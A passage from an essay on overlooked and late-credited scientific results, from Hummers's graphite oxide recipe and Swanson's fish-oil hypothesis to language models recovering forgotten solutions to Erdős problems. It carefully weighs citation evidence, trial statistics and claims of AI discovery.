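Credit for PCA is partly a matter of convention. De Leeuw complains that people often attribute it to Hotelling. Yet *Notes on the prehistory of principal components analysis* (2021) traces the two-variable case, the one in Pearson's example, to Julius Weisbach in 1840 and, independently, to Robert Adcock in 1877–78.

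### A faster way to oxidise graphite

Graphite is a stack of carbon layers, each one atom thick. Strong oxidation attaches oxygen-containing groups to the layers, producing graphite oxide, which disperses in water. Chemists can use ultrasound to split it into single sheets, called graphene oxide. Removing oxygen from the sheets gives a material resembling graphene, a single layer of pure carbon.

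The British chemist Benjamin Brodie first made graphite oxide in 1859 by repeatedly treating graphite with potassium chlorate and fuming nitric acid. In 1898 Ludwig Staudenmaier found a way to do this in one vessel. His method was still common in the 1950s, although it took a week of slow, careful additions and the mixture could explode at any time. In *Preparation of Graphitic Oxide*, Hummers and Offeman (1958) used potassium permanganate instead of the chlorate, in concentrated sulfuric acid with a little sodium nitrate and almost no water.

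| | Staudenmaier's method | Hummers and Offeman's method |
|---|---|---|
| Oxidant per gram of graphite | more than 10 g of potassium chlorate | 3 g of potassium permanganate |
| Time | about a week | under two hours |
| Carbon atoms per oxygen atom in the product | 2.89 | 2.25 |

The lower ratio means the graphite was more completely oxidised. The new recipe was safer, but permanganate and sulfuric acid form an oily manganese compound that can detonate above 55 °C, so the chemist has to keep the mixture cool (Dreyer, Park and colleagues, 2009, *The chemistry of graphene oxide*).

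Like Pearson, Hummers gets credit that partly belongs to someone earlier. *Chemistry with Graphene and Graphene Oxide* (2018) states that Georges Charpy described "the same procedure" in 1909, a slight overstatement, since Hummers and Offeman added the nitrate. But they listed Charpy among their predecessors, and Hummers suggested in his patent, *Preparation of graphitic acid*, that the nitrate might act mainly as a catalyst.

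### Graphene creates the demand

Before graphene, few people needed graphite oxide in any quantity. Hummers's patent mentions experiments on electrodes, colloids and the structure of inorganic compounds, and a suggestion that the material might serve as a lubricant. Chemists who did need graphite oxide knew Hummers's method. In the 1990s Anton Lerf and his colleagues used a modified version to make their samples while working out the structure of graphite oxide that most chemists now accept.

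In 2004 Konstantin Novoselov, Andre Geim and their colleagues isolated graphene from graphite crystals and found that it had remarkable electronic properties. In *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* (2013), Marx, Bornmann and colleagues counted 23,443 papers that mentioned graphene by February 2013 and looked for old publications that these papers cited unusually often. The four that stood out were the works of Brodie, Staudenmaier and Hummers on graphite oxide and Philip Wallace's 1947 theory of how electrons behave in graphite. Graphene researchers began citing Wallace more often immediately after 2004, and Hummers about two years later.

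Marx and colleagues ask whether researchers built on such old works from the start or identified them as forerunners only when reviews began to discuss the field's history. The delay for Hummers has a simpler explanation. Physicists could use Wallace's theory at once, whereas chemists first had to turn to graphite oxide to make graphene-like material in bulk. They then cited the recipe because they were following it. Some citations of Brodie look more like acknowledgements, and many of them have the wrong year, volume or page.

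Later chemists kept changing the recipe. *Structure and Synthesis of graphene oxide* (2019) lists methods as recent as one from 2018 that oxidises graphite foil in under five minutes at room temperature, but notes that the 1958 method is still widely used. The product varies strongly with the oxidant, the source of the graphite and the conditions, so chemists have good reason to name the procedure they started from. The publisher has counted 26,571 citations of Hummers and Offeman's paper.

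If chemists and physicists overlooked a paper, it was more likely Hanns-Peter Boehm's than Hummers and Offeman's. According to *The Development of Epitaxial Graphene For 21st Century Electronics* (2010), Boehm removed the oxygen from single layers of graphite oxide in 1962, becoming the first to produce and measure free flakes of graphene, 42 years before its celebrated isolation in 2004. Someone who followed up that result might have started the field early. Wider reading of Hummers and Offeman would have done little by itself, because their recipe didn't explain why anyone would want single layers.

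### Late citation without neglect

A late rise in citations can therefore follow at least three different histories.

| | Neglected idea | Known tool with a new use | Origin paper credited late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before citations rose | Little, although people could have benefited | Limited, because few people needed it | Wide |
| What changed | People found or reinvented the idea | A new field needed the tool | More of the idea's users cited its origin |
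| Example | Gallager's codes | Hummers's recipe | Pearson's paper |

Telling these histories apart requires tracing the use of the idea separately from citations of the paper. The same paper can also have more than one of these histories. Pearson's work did suffer some neglect, since Hotelling had to work out for himself something that Pearson had largely published 32 years earlier. The citation curve does not show this neglect and places the awakening about seventy years too late.

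The same doubt applies to other high-scoring papers. Ke and colleagues' lists date the awakening of Maurice Kendall's 1938 measure of rank correlation to 2004, Max Lorenz's 1905 curve for measuring inequality to 2005, and Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory of human motivation to 1998. By then, students had been learning all three from textbooks for decades. Of the 15 highest-scoring papers, 13 have awakening years between 1994 and 2007, although they were published between 1901 and 1958. Some of this bunching occurs because the score is biased toward recent awakenings, but it also suggests common causes, such as the growth of materials science and new citing habits, more than 13 separate discoveries of forgotten work.

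A count of sleeping beauties therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how many of these papers contained ideas that scientists had overlooked. Ke and colleagues write that fully explaining what wakes such papers would require examining them case by case. A high beauty coefficient is best treated as a reason to begin that work. Two papers are too few to generalise from, but Pearson's shows that a paper can score in the thousands even when its idea is in everyday use.

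## Swanson's fish oil hypothesis and the search for unconnected findings

Citation curves can exaggerate neglect, as Pearson's does, but they can also fail to show it at all when an idea depends on connecting two papers that are each regularly cited. Suppose one paper reports that a substance thins the blood, and another reports that patients with a certain disease have unusually thick blood. Specialists may read and cite both papers for years without anyone thinking of giving the substance to the patients.

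Don Swanson, a physicist who became a professor of library science at the University of Chicago, called such ideas undiscovered public knowledge. In 1986 he published an example, the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, and he then tried to develop a procedure for finding more. Revivals of old papers had often depended on luck. A colleague happened to remember Romans's supergravity paper, and a friend probably sent de Vries a reprint of Mendel's.

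### Two literatures about blood

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or emotional upset makes the blood vessels in the fingers constrict until blood stops flowing. Garfield explains in *Linking literatures* (1994) that Swanson noticed how often articles on the syndrome dealt with properties of patients' blood. He then looked for articles on anything that affects those properties, and fish oil stood out. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes two of the links he found, blood viscosity and platelet aggregation. Preiss and Stevenson (2017) add vascular reactivity in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*.

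| Link | In the fish oil literature | In the Raynaud's literature |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity (thickness) | Fish oil lowers it | Patients often have high viscosity |
| Platelet aggregation (clumping of the cells that form clots) | Fish oil reduces it | Patients' platelets clump readily |
| Vascular reactivity (how readily vessels constrict) | Fish oil reduces it | Patients' vessels constrict too readily |

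Swanson called fish oil A, each property in the first column B, and Raynaud's syndrome C. One literature connects A to B and another connects B to C, so A may affect C. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil's effects on the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. No citations or other bibliographic clues linked the two groups.

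This shows only that nobody had published the idea. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, acknowledge that someone may have thought of it privately. They also do not regard such a chain as proof that A affects C. The chain gives a reason to run a trial, but fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany the attacks without causing them.

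### The Albany trial

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported the first results of such a trial in April 1988 and published the full study, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, in 1989. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the assessors knew which. The fish oil supplied 6.6 grams of omega-3 fatty acids a day. Everyone took olive oil for the last five weeks of the 17-week trial. At the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, the researchers exposed the patients to air and to water as cold as 10 °C, and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger.

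In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks (p = 0.04). Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease, benefited. At the six- or twelve-week visit, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. In the coldest water, finger blood pressure was 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil (p = 0.02).

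These are encouraging results from a small trial. The researchers reported p = 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9, but by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in fish oil's favour about 12% of the time if the oil did nothing.

Swanson presented the trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). He did not say that the Albany researchers had read his 1986 paper, and they probably had not needed to. They said they ran the trial because omega-3 fatty acids improve the response of blood vessels when tissue is short of blood. This reason resembles one of Swanson's links, and their first report came long enough after his paper that he could have influenced them. But related ideas were already circulating. *Evening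 primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (Belch, Shaw and colleagues, 1985) had reported a test of another fatty-acid oil on 21 patients. The researchers hoped that the body would convert the oil into a substance that doctors already gave by injection.

Swanson and Smalheiser's wording also suggests that the trial was independent of Swanson's work. They wrote that their later work on the amino acid arginine "led to" a proposal for a clinical trial, but called the fish oil case only a "successful prediction". If Swanson knew that he had prompted the Albany trial, he had good reason to mention it. Most likely the Albany group came up with the same hypothesis independently. If so, the trial supports his reasoning but is not evidence that publishing the hypothesis made the test happen sooner.

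### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson used eleven indirect connections to propose that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a disturbance that moves across the surface of the brain, and other researchers had suggested that spreading depression plays a part in migraine. A longer chain began with magnesium-deficient rats, which scientists had used as a model of epilepsy, a disease associated with migraine.

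In 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser reported that more than 12 research groups had found either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements. Garfield had put the number at at least eight in 1994, citing the same article by Swanson. Findings from several independent groups are better support than one trial of 32 patients, but the count combines two kinds of evidence. Improvement with supplements is direct evidence about treatment, whereas low magnesium could be an effect of migraine. The count also leaves out any groups that looked for these results and didn't find them.

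### Why the method produces too many candidates

Swanson found the fish oil connection by hand. He and Neil Smalheiser then wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with such searches in MEDLINE, a database that held 8 million medical records in 1996. The user starts with a problem C, such as a disease, and the program suggests possible factors A. Once the user chooses one, the program collects the titles of articles on A and on C, lists the words that occur in both sets, and removes about 5,000 uninformative words. For each remaining word, it displays the titles that contain it, and the user reads them to judge whether they form an argument.

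Researchers call this kind of search literature-based discovery. In open discovery the user specifies only one end of the chain, and in closed discovery both ends. Preiss and Stevenson describe a fully automatic version, which stores the literature in a large table $M$ with a row and a column for every term. An entry is positive if some article relates the two terms and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives $M^2$, in which an entry is positive if some third term relates to both. The candidates are the positive entries of

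$$\text{norm}(M^2) - \text{norm}(M)$$

where norm changes every positive entry to 1. If the three links above were the only ones between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, their entry would be 3 in $M^2$ and 0 in $M$. The difference after norm is 1, so the program would propose the pair.

The program would also propose a great many other pairs. Preiss and Stevenson count over 92,000 different words in the titles of medical articles up to 2005, and over 561,000 pairs of words that occur together in a title, or about 12 partners per word. A word with 12 partners links 66 pairs of other words, so if every word had 12 partners, there would be about six million chains. The true number must be much larger, because general words such as "patient" have far more partners than average.

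Longer chains make this problem worse. In a reply to Swanson, Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, suggested that the fish oil argument might really need two intermediate steps, and welcomed the wider range of hypotheses that such chains would produce. Preiss and Stevenson later counted the chains between pairs of terms for which the literature already contained a proposed connection. They used 70 million relations that a program had extracted from medical abstracts, limited to the period of each original discovery. Before any filtering, they found:

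| Pair | Chains with one linking term | Chains with two |
|---|---|---|
| Raynaud's and fish oil | 2 | 1,386 |
| Migraine and magnesium | 81 | 49,877 |
| Somatomedin C (a substance in the blood that growth hormone increases) and arginine | 232 | 132,514 |
| Alzheimer's and oestrogen | 490 | 424,712 |

These are chains between pairs that someone had already chosen. In open discovery, the researcher does not know which pair to look at.

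A program can reduce the number of candidates by ignoring whole categories such as geographic areas, dropping terms that link to nearly everything, or accepting a link only when a sentence states a relation such as "treats". Preiss and Stevenson consider the number of one-step candidates for a single term manageable with filters like these. But Kim and Song (2019), in *A context-based ABC model for literature-based discovery*, still consider expert checking essential when a program relies on terms that merely occur together.

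Even a sensible chain does not establish whether A helps or harms. Clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that it might also worsen patients' thinking. Only a trial could show which effect was larger. A program produces each candidate in a fraction of a second, but an expert may need hours to assess it, and a clinical team needs months or years to test it.

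### Scoring a search on known answers

Researchers have no list of correct answers for checking a system that proposes new connections, so they have mostly tested whether it can find known ones. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, developed computer-based searches and replicated the fish oil discovery. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered it with a partly automatic method. Six of the seven discoveries that Preiss and Stevenson assembled for such a test came from Swanson and Smalheiser's 1996 list.

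Finding these examples again is weak evidence that a system can make discoveries, because the designers know the answer and can adjust the search until it appears. Gordon and Lindsay used only publications from 1983 to 1985, and Cameron and colleagues added related terms by hand at both ends of the chain. These may be reasonable choices, but someone looking for an unknown connection would not know which years or terms to choose. The test also doesn't measure how many worthless candidates the system returned alongside the right one.

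A system can even connect the right pair for the wrong reason. When Preiss and Stevenson looked for single terms linking Raynaud's to fish oil, they found two, "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". A score based only on whether the system connected the pair would count this as a success. After they removed both links, most of their filtered searches failed to replicate Swanson's discovery. One cause was that their medical dictionary lists "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" as separate terms. Blood viscosity did appear as a link when they allowed connections through two terms instead of one.

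The main alternative is time-slicing. The system receives only articles published before a certain date, and researchers check its proposals against connections that appear in later articles. This gives many more test cases, and the designers cannot easily tune the system to all of them. However, the method counts a proposal as wrong if nobody has published it yet, even if it is a good idea that is still neglected, so it favors systems that predict what scientists would have found without them.

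A more practical test is whether scientists use these systems and make discoveries with them. As late as 2010, *EpiphaNet*, a paper on another such system, noted that hardly anyone had studied scientists using them and that few biomedical researchers had taken up Swanson's ideas.

### Ideas from language models

Unlike word-matching programs, language models can propose connections in full sentences and give reasons for them. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tested whether scientists find such proposals interesting. The final version appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026.

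Their system, SciMuse, uses a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, in which two concepts are connected if they occur together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. SciMuse gave the language model GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by two researchers and prompted it to suggest a surprising project they could do together. For a third of the ideas, it also supplied two concepts that no paper had connected and that a second model predicted would be well cited once connected. This resembles Swanson's search for missing links. For another third, it supplied a random pair of concepts, and for the rest it supplied only the titles.

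Gu and Krenn sent 48 ideas to each of 110 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society, nearly all of them natural scientists. The leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). They gave 24.9% of the ideas a 4 or 5, but the most common rating was 1, and the mean was 2.40.

| What GPT-4 received | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and a pair with high predicted citations | 2.35 | 23.3% |
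| Titles and a random pair | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Titles only | 2.41 | 26.2% |

Identifying promising gaps in the literature thus did not make the ideas more interesting. The concept network was more useful for sorting ideas afterwards. A small neural network was trained on the ratings, using only properties of the concept pairs and not the text of the ideas. When it selected sets of five ideas, about half had received a 4 or 5, roughly twice the rate of a random choice.

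In a smaller comparison, people did about as well as the models. Seven doctoral students wrote 148 ideas from similar material, with ten minutes for each idea and no internet. Six group leaders, who did not know where any idea came from, gave a 4 or 5 to 29% of the students' ideas, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of the newer GPT-5.2's. The differences are too small to rank the three.

### Interesting and confirmed

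Gu and Krenn did not test whether the ideas were correct. They define interest as enough curiosity to justify further thought, and distinguish it from importance and feasibility. They cite two studies of ideas for language-processing research. In one, 79 reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than people's, but the other, with 43 participants, found the AI's ideas harder to carry out.

Ratings may also work against the kind of connection Swanson looked for. The group leaders gave lower ratings to projects with researchers whose work was further from their own. They may have disliked remote combinations or been less interested in other people's fields, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

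Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a similar preference in a much larger survey, in which 6,749 scientists judged ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A Raynaud's specialist in 1985 might well have given Swanson's fish oil hypothesis a low score for the same reasons. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the experts, so they are not yet a good substitute.

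Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". One way to make this cycle routine is to connect an AI system to a laboratory. *KI-Wissenschaftler stellt eigenständig biologische Hypothesen auf und testet sie im Labor*, a German news report, describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that forms hypotheses about baker's yeast and plans and evaluates its own experiments.

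Yeast grows quickly and cheaply, whereas the Albany trial took 17 weeks and 32 volunteers to test one hypothesis and still left doubt. Zitnik contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a program can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. A long list of candidates is therefore much less of an obstacle in mathematics.

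## Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems found by AI

In mathematics, a published proof settles a question as soon as someone interested in that question finds it. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solver. Other mathematicians published answers to some of them where few people interested in the questions would look. Since October 2025, people have used language models to find many of these answers. The Erdős problems are therefore the clearest case of AI recovering overlooked published results.

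### What "open" means on Bloom's list

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began listing Erdős's problems in early 2023 because he kept losing track of which ones people had solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he put the list on a website for his own convenience and half expected nobody else to use it. Where Erdős had stated a problem unclearly, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. On 31 October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open.

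"Open" on Bloom's site means only that he knows of no paper with a solution, according to Futurism's *Do the Math*. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) write that, in practice, the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Under either definition, a problem listed as open may already have been solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

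Forgotten solutions waste mathematicians' time. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent a while on Problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

### Ten answers and a deleted post

Sawhney, who was at Columbia University by October 2025, was browsing the site one evening when he came across Problem 339, which concerns sums of distinct whole numbers from a given set and looked too easy to still be open. He told Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that in the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference. This time he gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed the problem in a 100-page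 paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, and checking them all for one result would have taken a person a very long time.

Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to run the same search on every problem marked open. They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it and asked it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. GPT-5 also filtered the responses. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to 10 problems and noteworthy partial results on 10 more. They saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. The search also revealed a misprint in one problem. For Problem 848, GPT-5 contributed a new idea that, combined with suggestions from commenters on the site, led to a solution.

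Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found references he personally had not known about. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder observed that the row overshadowed a useful result, because mathematicians have difficulty finding scattered papers with inconsistent terminology.

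GPT-5 had supplied references for the solutions it found. Weil's post presented these existing solutions as new discoveries, and some critics overcorrected by blaming the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

### Problem 1043

One of the ten shows how a published solution can still be lost. In 1958 Erdős and two colleagues considered the set of points $z$ in the complex plane where $|f(z)| \le 1$ for a monic polynomial $f$ (one whose highest power has coefficient 1, such as $z^2-1$). They asked whether there is always a line on which the projection, or shadow, of this set has length at most 2.

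Simple examples suggest that there is. For $f(z)=z$ the region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow has length 2 in every direction. For $f(z)=z^2-1$ the region is a figure of eight lying on its side, about 2.83 long and 1 high, so its shadow on a vertical line has length 1.

The true answer is no, and Christian Pommerenke published it in 1961. His counterexample comes from a star with five equal arms. If each arm has length $4^{1/5}$, or about 1.32, the shortest shadow the star can cast is

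$$4^{1/5}\,(1+\cos 36^\circ) \approx 2.387$$

Pommerenke had a theorem that the region of a monic polynomial can approximate such a star. He used it to find a polynomial whose region has a shadow longer than 2.386 in every direction.

He put this in a brief remark between two theorems, in a 1961 paper that solved several other problems from the same 1958 list. He referred to the question only as "Problem 10a" in a numbered reference. For the star, he cited an earlier paper he had written in German, which contains most of the work. Even the reviewer who summarised the 1961 paper for mathematicians' main reviewing database missed the remark. A search for the question's wording would have had little to match, and Bloom's number for the problem did not exist until more than sixty years later. GPT-5 found the remark, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could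 check them.

The solution to Problem 515 was hard to find because it was stated in different terms. The problem asks about integrals of $|f|^{-\lambda}$ along a path, where $f$ is a function of a complex variable. A 1984 paper proved a theorem about integrals of $e^{-F}$ for a broad class of functions $F$. Since $|f|^{-\lambda} = e^{-\lambda\log|f|}$, and $\lambda\log|f|$ belongs to that class, the theorem solves the problem. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that points out the connection on page 27, which had also been overlooked.

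For Problem 750, the model also had to make an inference. The problem asks for a graph, a network of points and lines, in which any $m$ points include nearly $m/2$ with no lines between them. A 1982 paper had partly answered a different question by proving that nearly all of the $m$ points can be split into two groups with no lines inside either group. The larger group must contain almost half the points, as Erdős's problem requires. Swanson looked for connections of this kind, but a mathematician can confirm this one in a minute.

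### Seven hundred problems, thirteen answers

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger search that Google DeepMind ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. The company's research agent, Aletheia, which writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, was applied to the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's checker passed 212 responses as possibly correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

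| How the answer arose | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia solved the whole problem, with no earlier solution known | 2 | 652, 1051 |
| Aletheia solved part of the problem, with no earlier solution known | 2 | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia produced a proof, and people then found an earlier solution | 4 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia identified a solution in the literature | 5 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

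The study found four apparently new answers and nine old ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) instead gives five new and eight old, probably from an earlier version of the study. After the study first appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent commenter on Bloom's site, pointed out that he had already posted the construction in Aletheia's solution to Problem 935. Feng and colleagues then moved that solution out of the new group.

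The number of answers counted as new fell from nine to four as the literature was sorted out, and none of the reductions came from finding a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had also discovered the remaining four but never thought them worth publishing. Their experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself, though Aletheia and several mathematicians later extended the solution to Problem 1051 into one. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

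The other 50 technically correct responses answered the wrong question. Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's site and often chose a different meaning for a technical term, which could make a problem trivial. Sometimes the site had copied a problem wrongly. It had copied Problem 75 correctly, but from a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it.

Checking whether a proof was correct was easier than checking whether it was new and relevant. Searching for earlier solutions and working out the intended meaning of the problems was the longest and hardest part of the project. AI made it much faster to find forgotten solutions, but it also produced proofs that people had to compare with the literature.

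### Problem 333 and the public tally

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, a fellow hobbyist, had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 and found that it did better if they did not tell it that a problem was unsolved. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, about sums of sets of integers, and described the problem as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

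Aletheia had found the existing solution in print about two weeks earlier, but DeepMind had not yet announced its results when another system rederived an answer. Barreto later co-authored DeepMind's paper.

People can lose track of even their own answers. Fields Medalist Martin Hairer contributed an unpublished problem to a test of AI systems in February 2026, but he had overlooked a partial proof in an archived copy of his own website. Other lists of open problems also include questions that have already been answered. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection, dropped a question from a well-known list in group theory after a review found the answer in the literature.

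The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki to record AI's contributions to each Erdős problem. *From Solvers to Research* counts its entries up to 30 June 2026, after which they were no longer updated.

| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI search for earlier or related literature | 77 |
| AI worked largely alone, no comparable result known | 57 |
| AI worked largely alone, comparable result found afterwards | 24 |
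| AI worked largely alone from literature already known to be relevant | 37 |
| People and AI both contributed significantly | 116 |

The second and third rows give a rough estimate of how often an apparently original AI result turns out to have a precedent. People had found comparable earlier work for 24 of the 81 problems in these rows, or about 30%. The true share could be higher, because problems move from the second row to the third as people find old papers. The estimate is also unreliable because the categories overlap, the entries include partial and incorrect results, and nobody recorded how many attempts failed.

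### Proofs a model may have read

When a model produces a proof that has already been published, it may have worked the proof out itself or learned it in training. Historians are similarly unsure whether Carl Correns worked out the laws of inheritance himself or learned them from Mendel's paper.

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan ran into this problem when they asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The question was how few parity checks can exclude a certain family of patterns, with one pattern for each group of two or more points in a network of $n$ points. GPT-5 at first kept answering that the number was about $n$, and at one stage cited an online discussion that had never taken place. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant proof that at least $n/2$ checks are necessary. They then showed without its help that $n/2$, rounded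 down, is always enough.

They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half of the argument was exactly the same as Alon's. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question afresh, it named Alon's paper and the theorem number. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced the proof without recognising where it came from. If so, GPT-5 had recovered an existing proof that looked new to the people who received it, and Alon would have got no credit if they had not come across his paper.

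Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to see whether it had opened the earlier solutions, but the logs can't show what the model retained from training. Some of the four rediscoveries look more suspicious than others. Problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened that paper but mentioned its sequel many times, and Feng and colleagues think it very likely that the model had absorbed the answer. For Problem 659, the earlier source was a 2014 blog post that omitted one case, so Aletheia could not have copied the whole proof from there.

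Problem 935 is the best candidate for real reinvention. Van Doorn posted his construction on 20 November 2025, after the model's training data ended, and the logs show no visit to the page, so Aletheia cannot have taken the construction from him. It may have drawn on other sources, since the argument uses standard facts about a classical equation and Feng and colleagues put it at the level of a graduate exercise.

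A test with fixed dates avoids part of this difficulty. Epoch AI (2026) selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and people or AI have since solved 17 of them. As of late October, every model evaluated had a published training cutoff earlier than any of these solutions. The models could not have memorised these solutions, though they could have memorised an older one that nobody had noticed.

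### Why recovery worked here

Sawhney and Sellke started with 685 precise questions from Bloom's list, all of which someone had already thought worth writing down. Swanson's successors had to rank enormous numbers of possible connections without knowing which ones mattered. But relying on a list means the method can only recover forgotten answers to the questions on it, so it would miss a forgotten idea that answers a question nobody has thought to ask.

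The literature also had to be in a form that a model could read. Pommerenke's remark was in a journal that GPT-5 could examine page by page. Given the text, the model could search by meaning, and it matched Erdős's question to papers that used different terms, another language or a more general theorem.

Finally, people could check the answers. Problem 397 is a good illustration. It asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two equal products from different numbers of the form $\binom{2m}{m}$, which is the number of ways to choose $m$ things from $2m$. Aletheia gave a formula that produces infinitely many. Its first case is

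$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}$$

The four small numbers are 20, 70, 6 and 924, and $\binom{100}{50}$ is exactly 3.96 times $\binom{98}{49}$. The two sides agree because $20\times70\times3.96$ and $6\times924$ both equal 5,544. A reader can confirm this with a calculator, without trusting the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person discussing the test online had called the question "too easy".

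Confirming that no solution exists in print is much harder. Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed AI searches on the site, and Bubeck and colleagues regard these as a "soft certificate" that a solution is probably not in the literature. Searches can miss earlier work, and the outside experts consulted by Feng and colleagues kept finding precedents for results that had looked new.

These conditions explain why the searches succeeded, but the recovered results were mostly minor. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions have no wider implications. A mathematician who solves an obscure one may not publish the solution, and other people rarely cite it. Finding such a solution corrects the list and spares people like Sawhney wasted effort. This is useful, but engineers would have gained much more by rereading Gallager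 in 1980.

### What a forgotten proof is worth now

AI systems have since solved major open problems themselves. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result without hesitation for one of the field's leading journals. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten more open problems, all with computer-checked proofs.

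In September OpenAI released a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. It constructs a fluid flow whose speed grows without limit in finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which oversees the prize, described the problem that month as "apparently" settled, with its evaluation still to come. In October OpenAI released 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems it had posed to its systems. Most averaged three hours of computing each.

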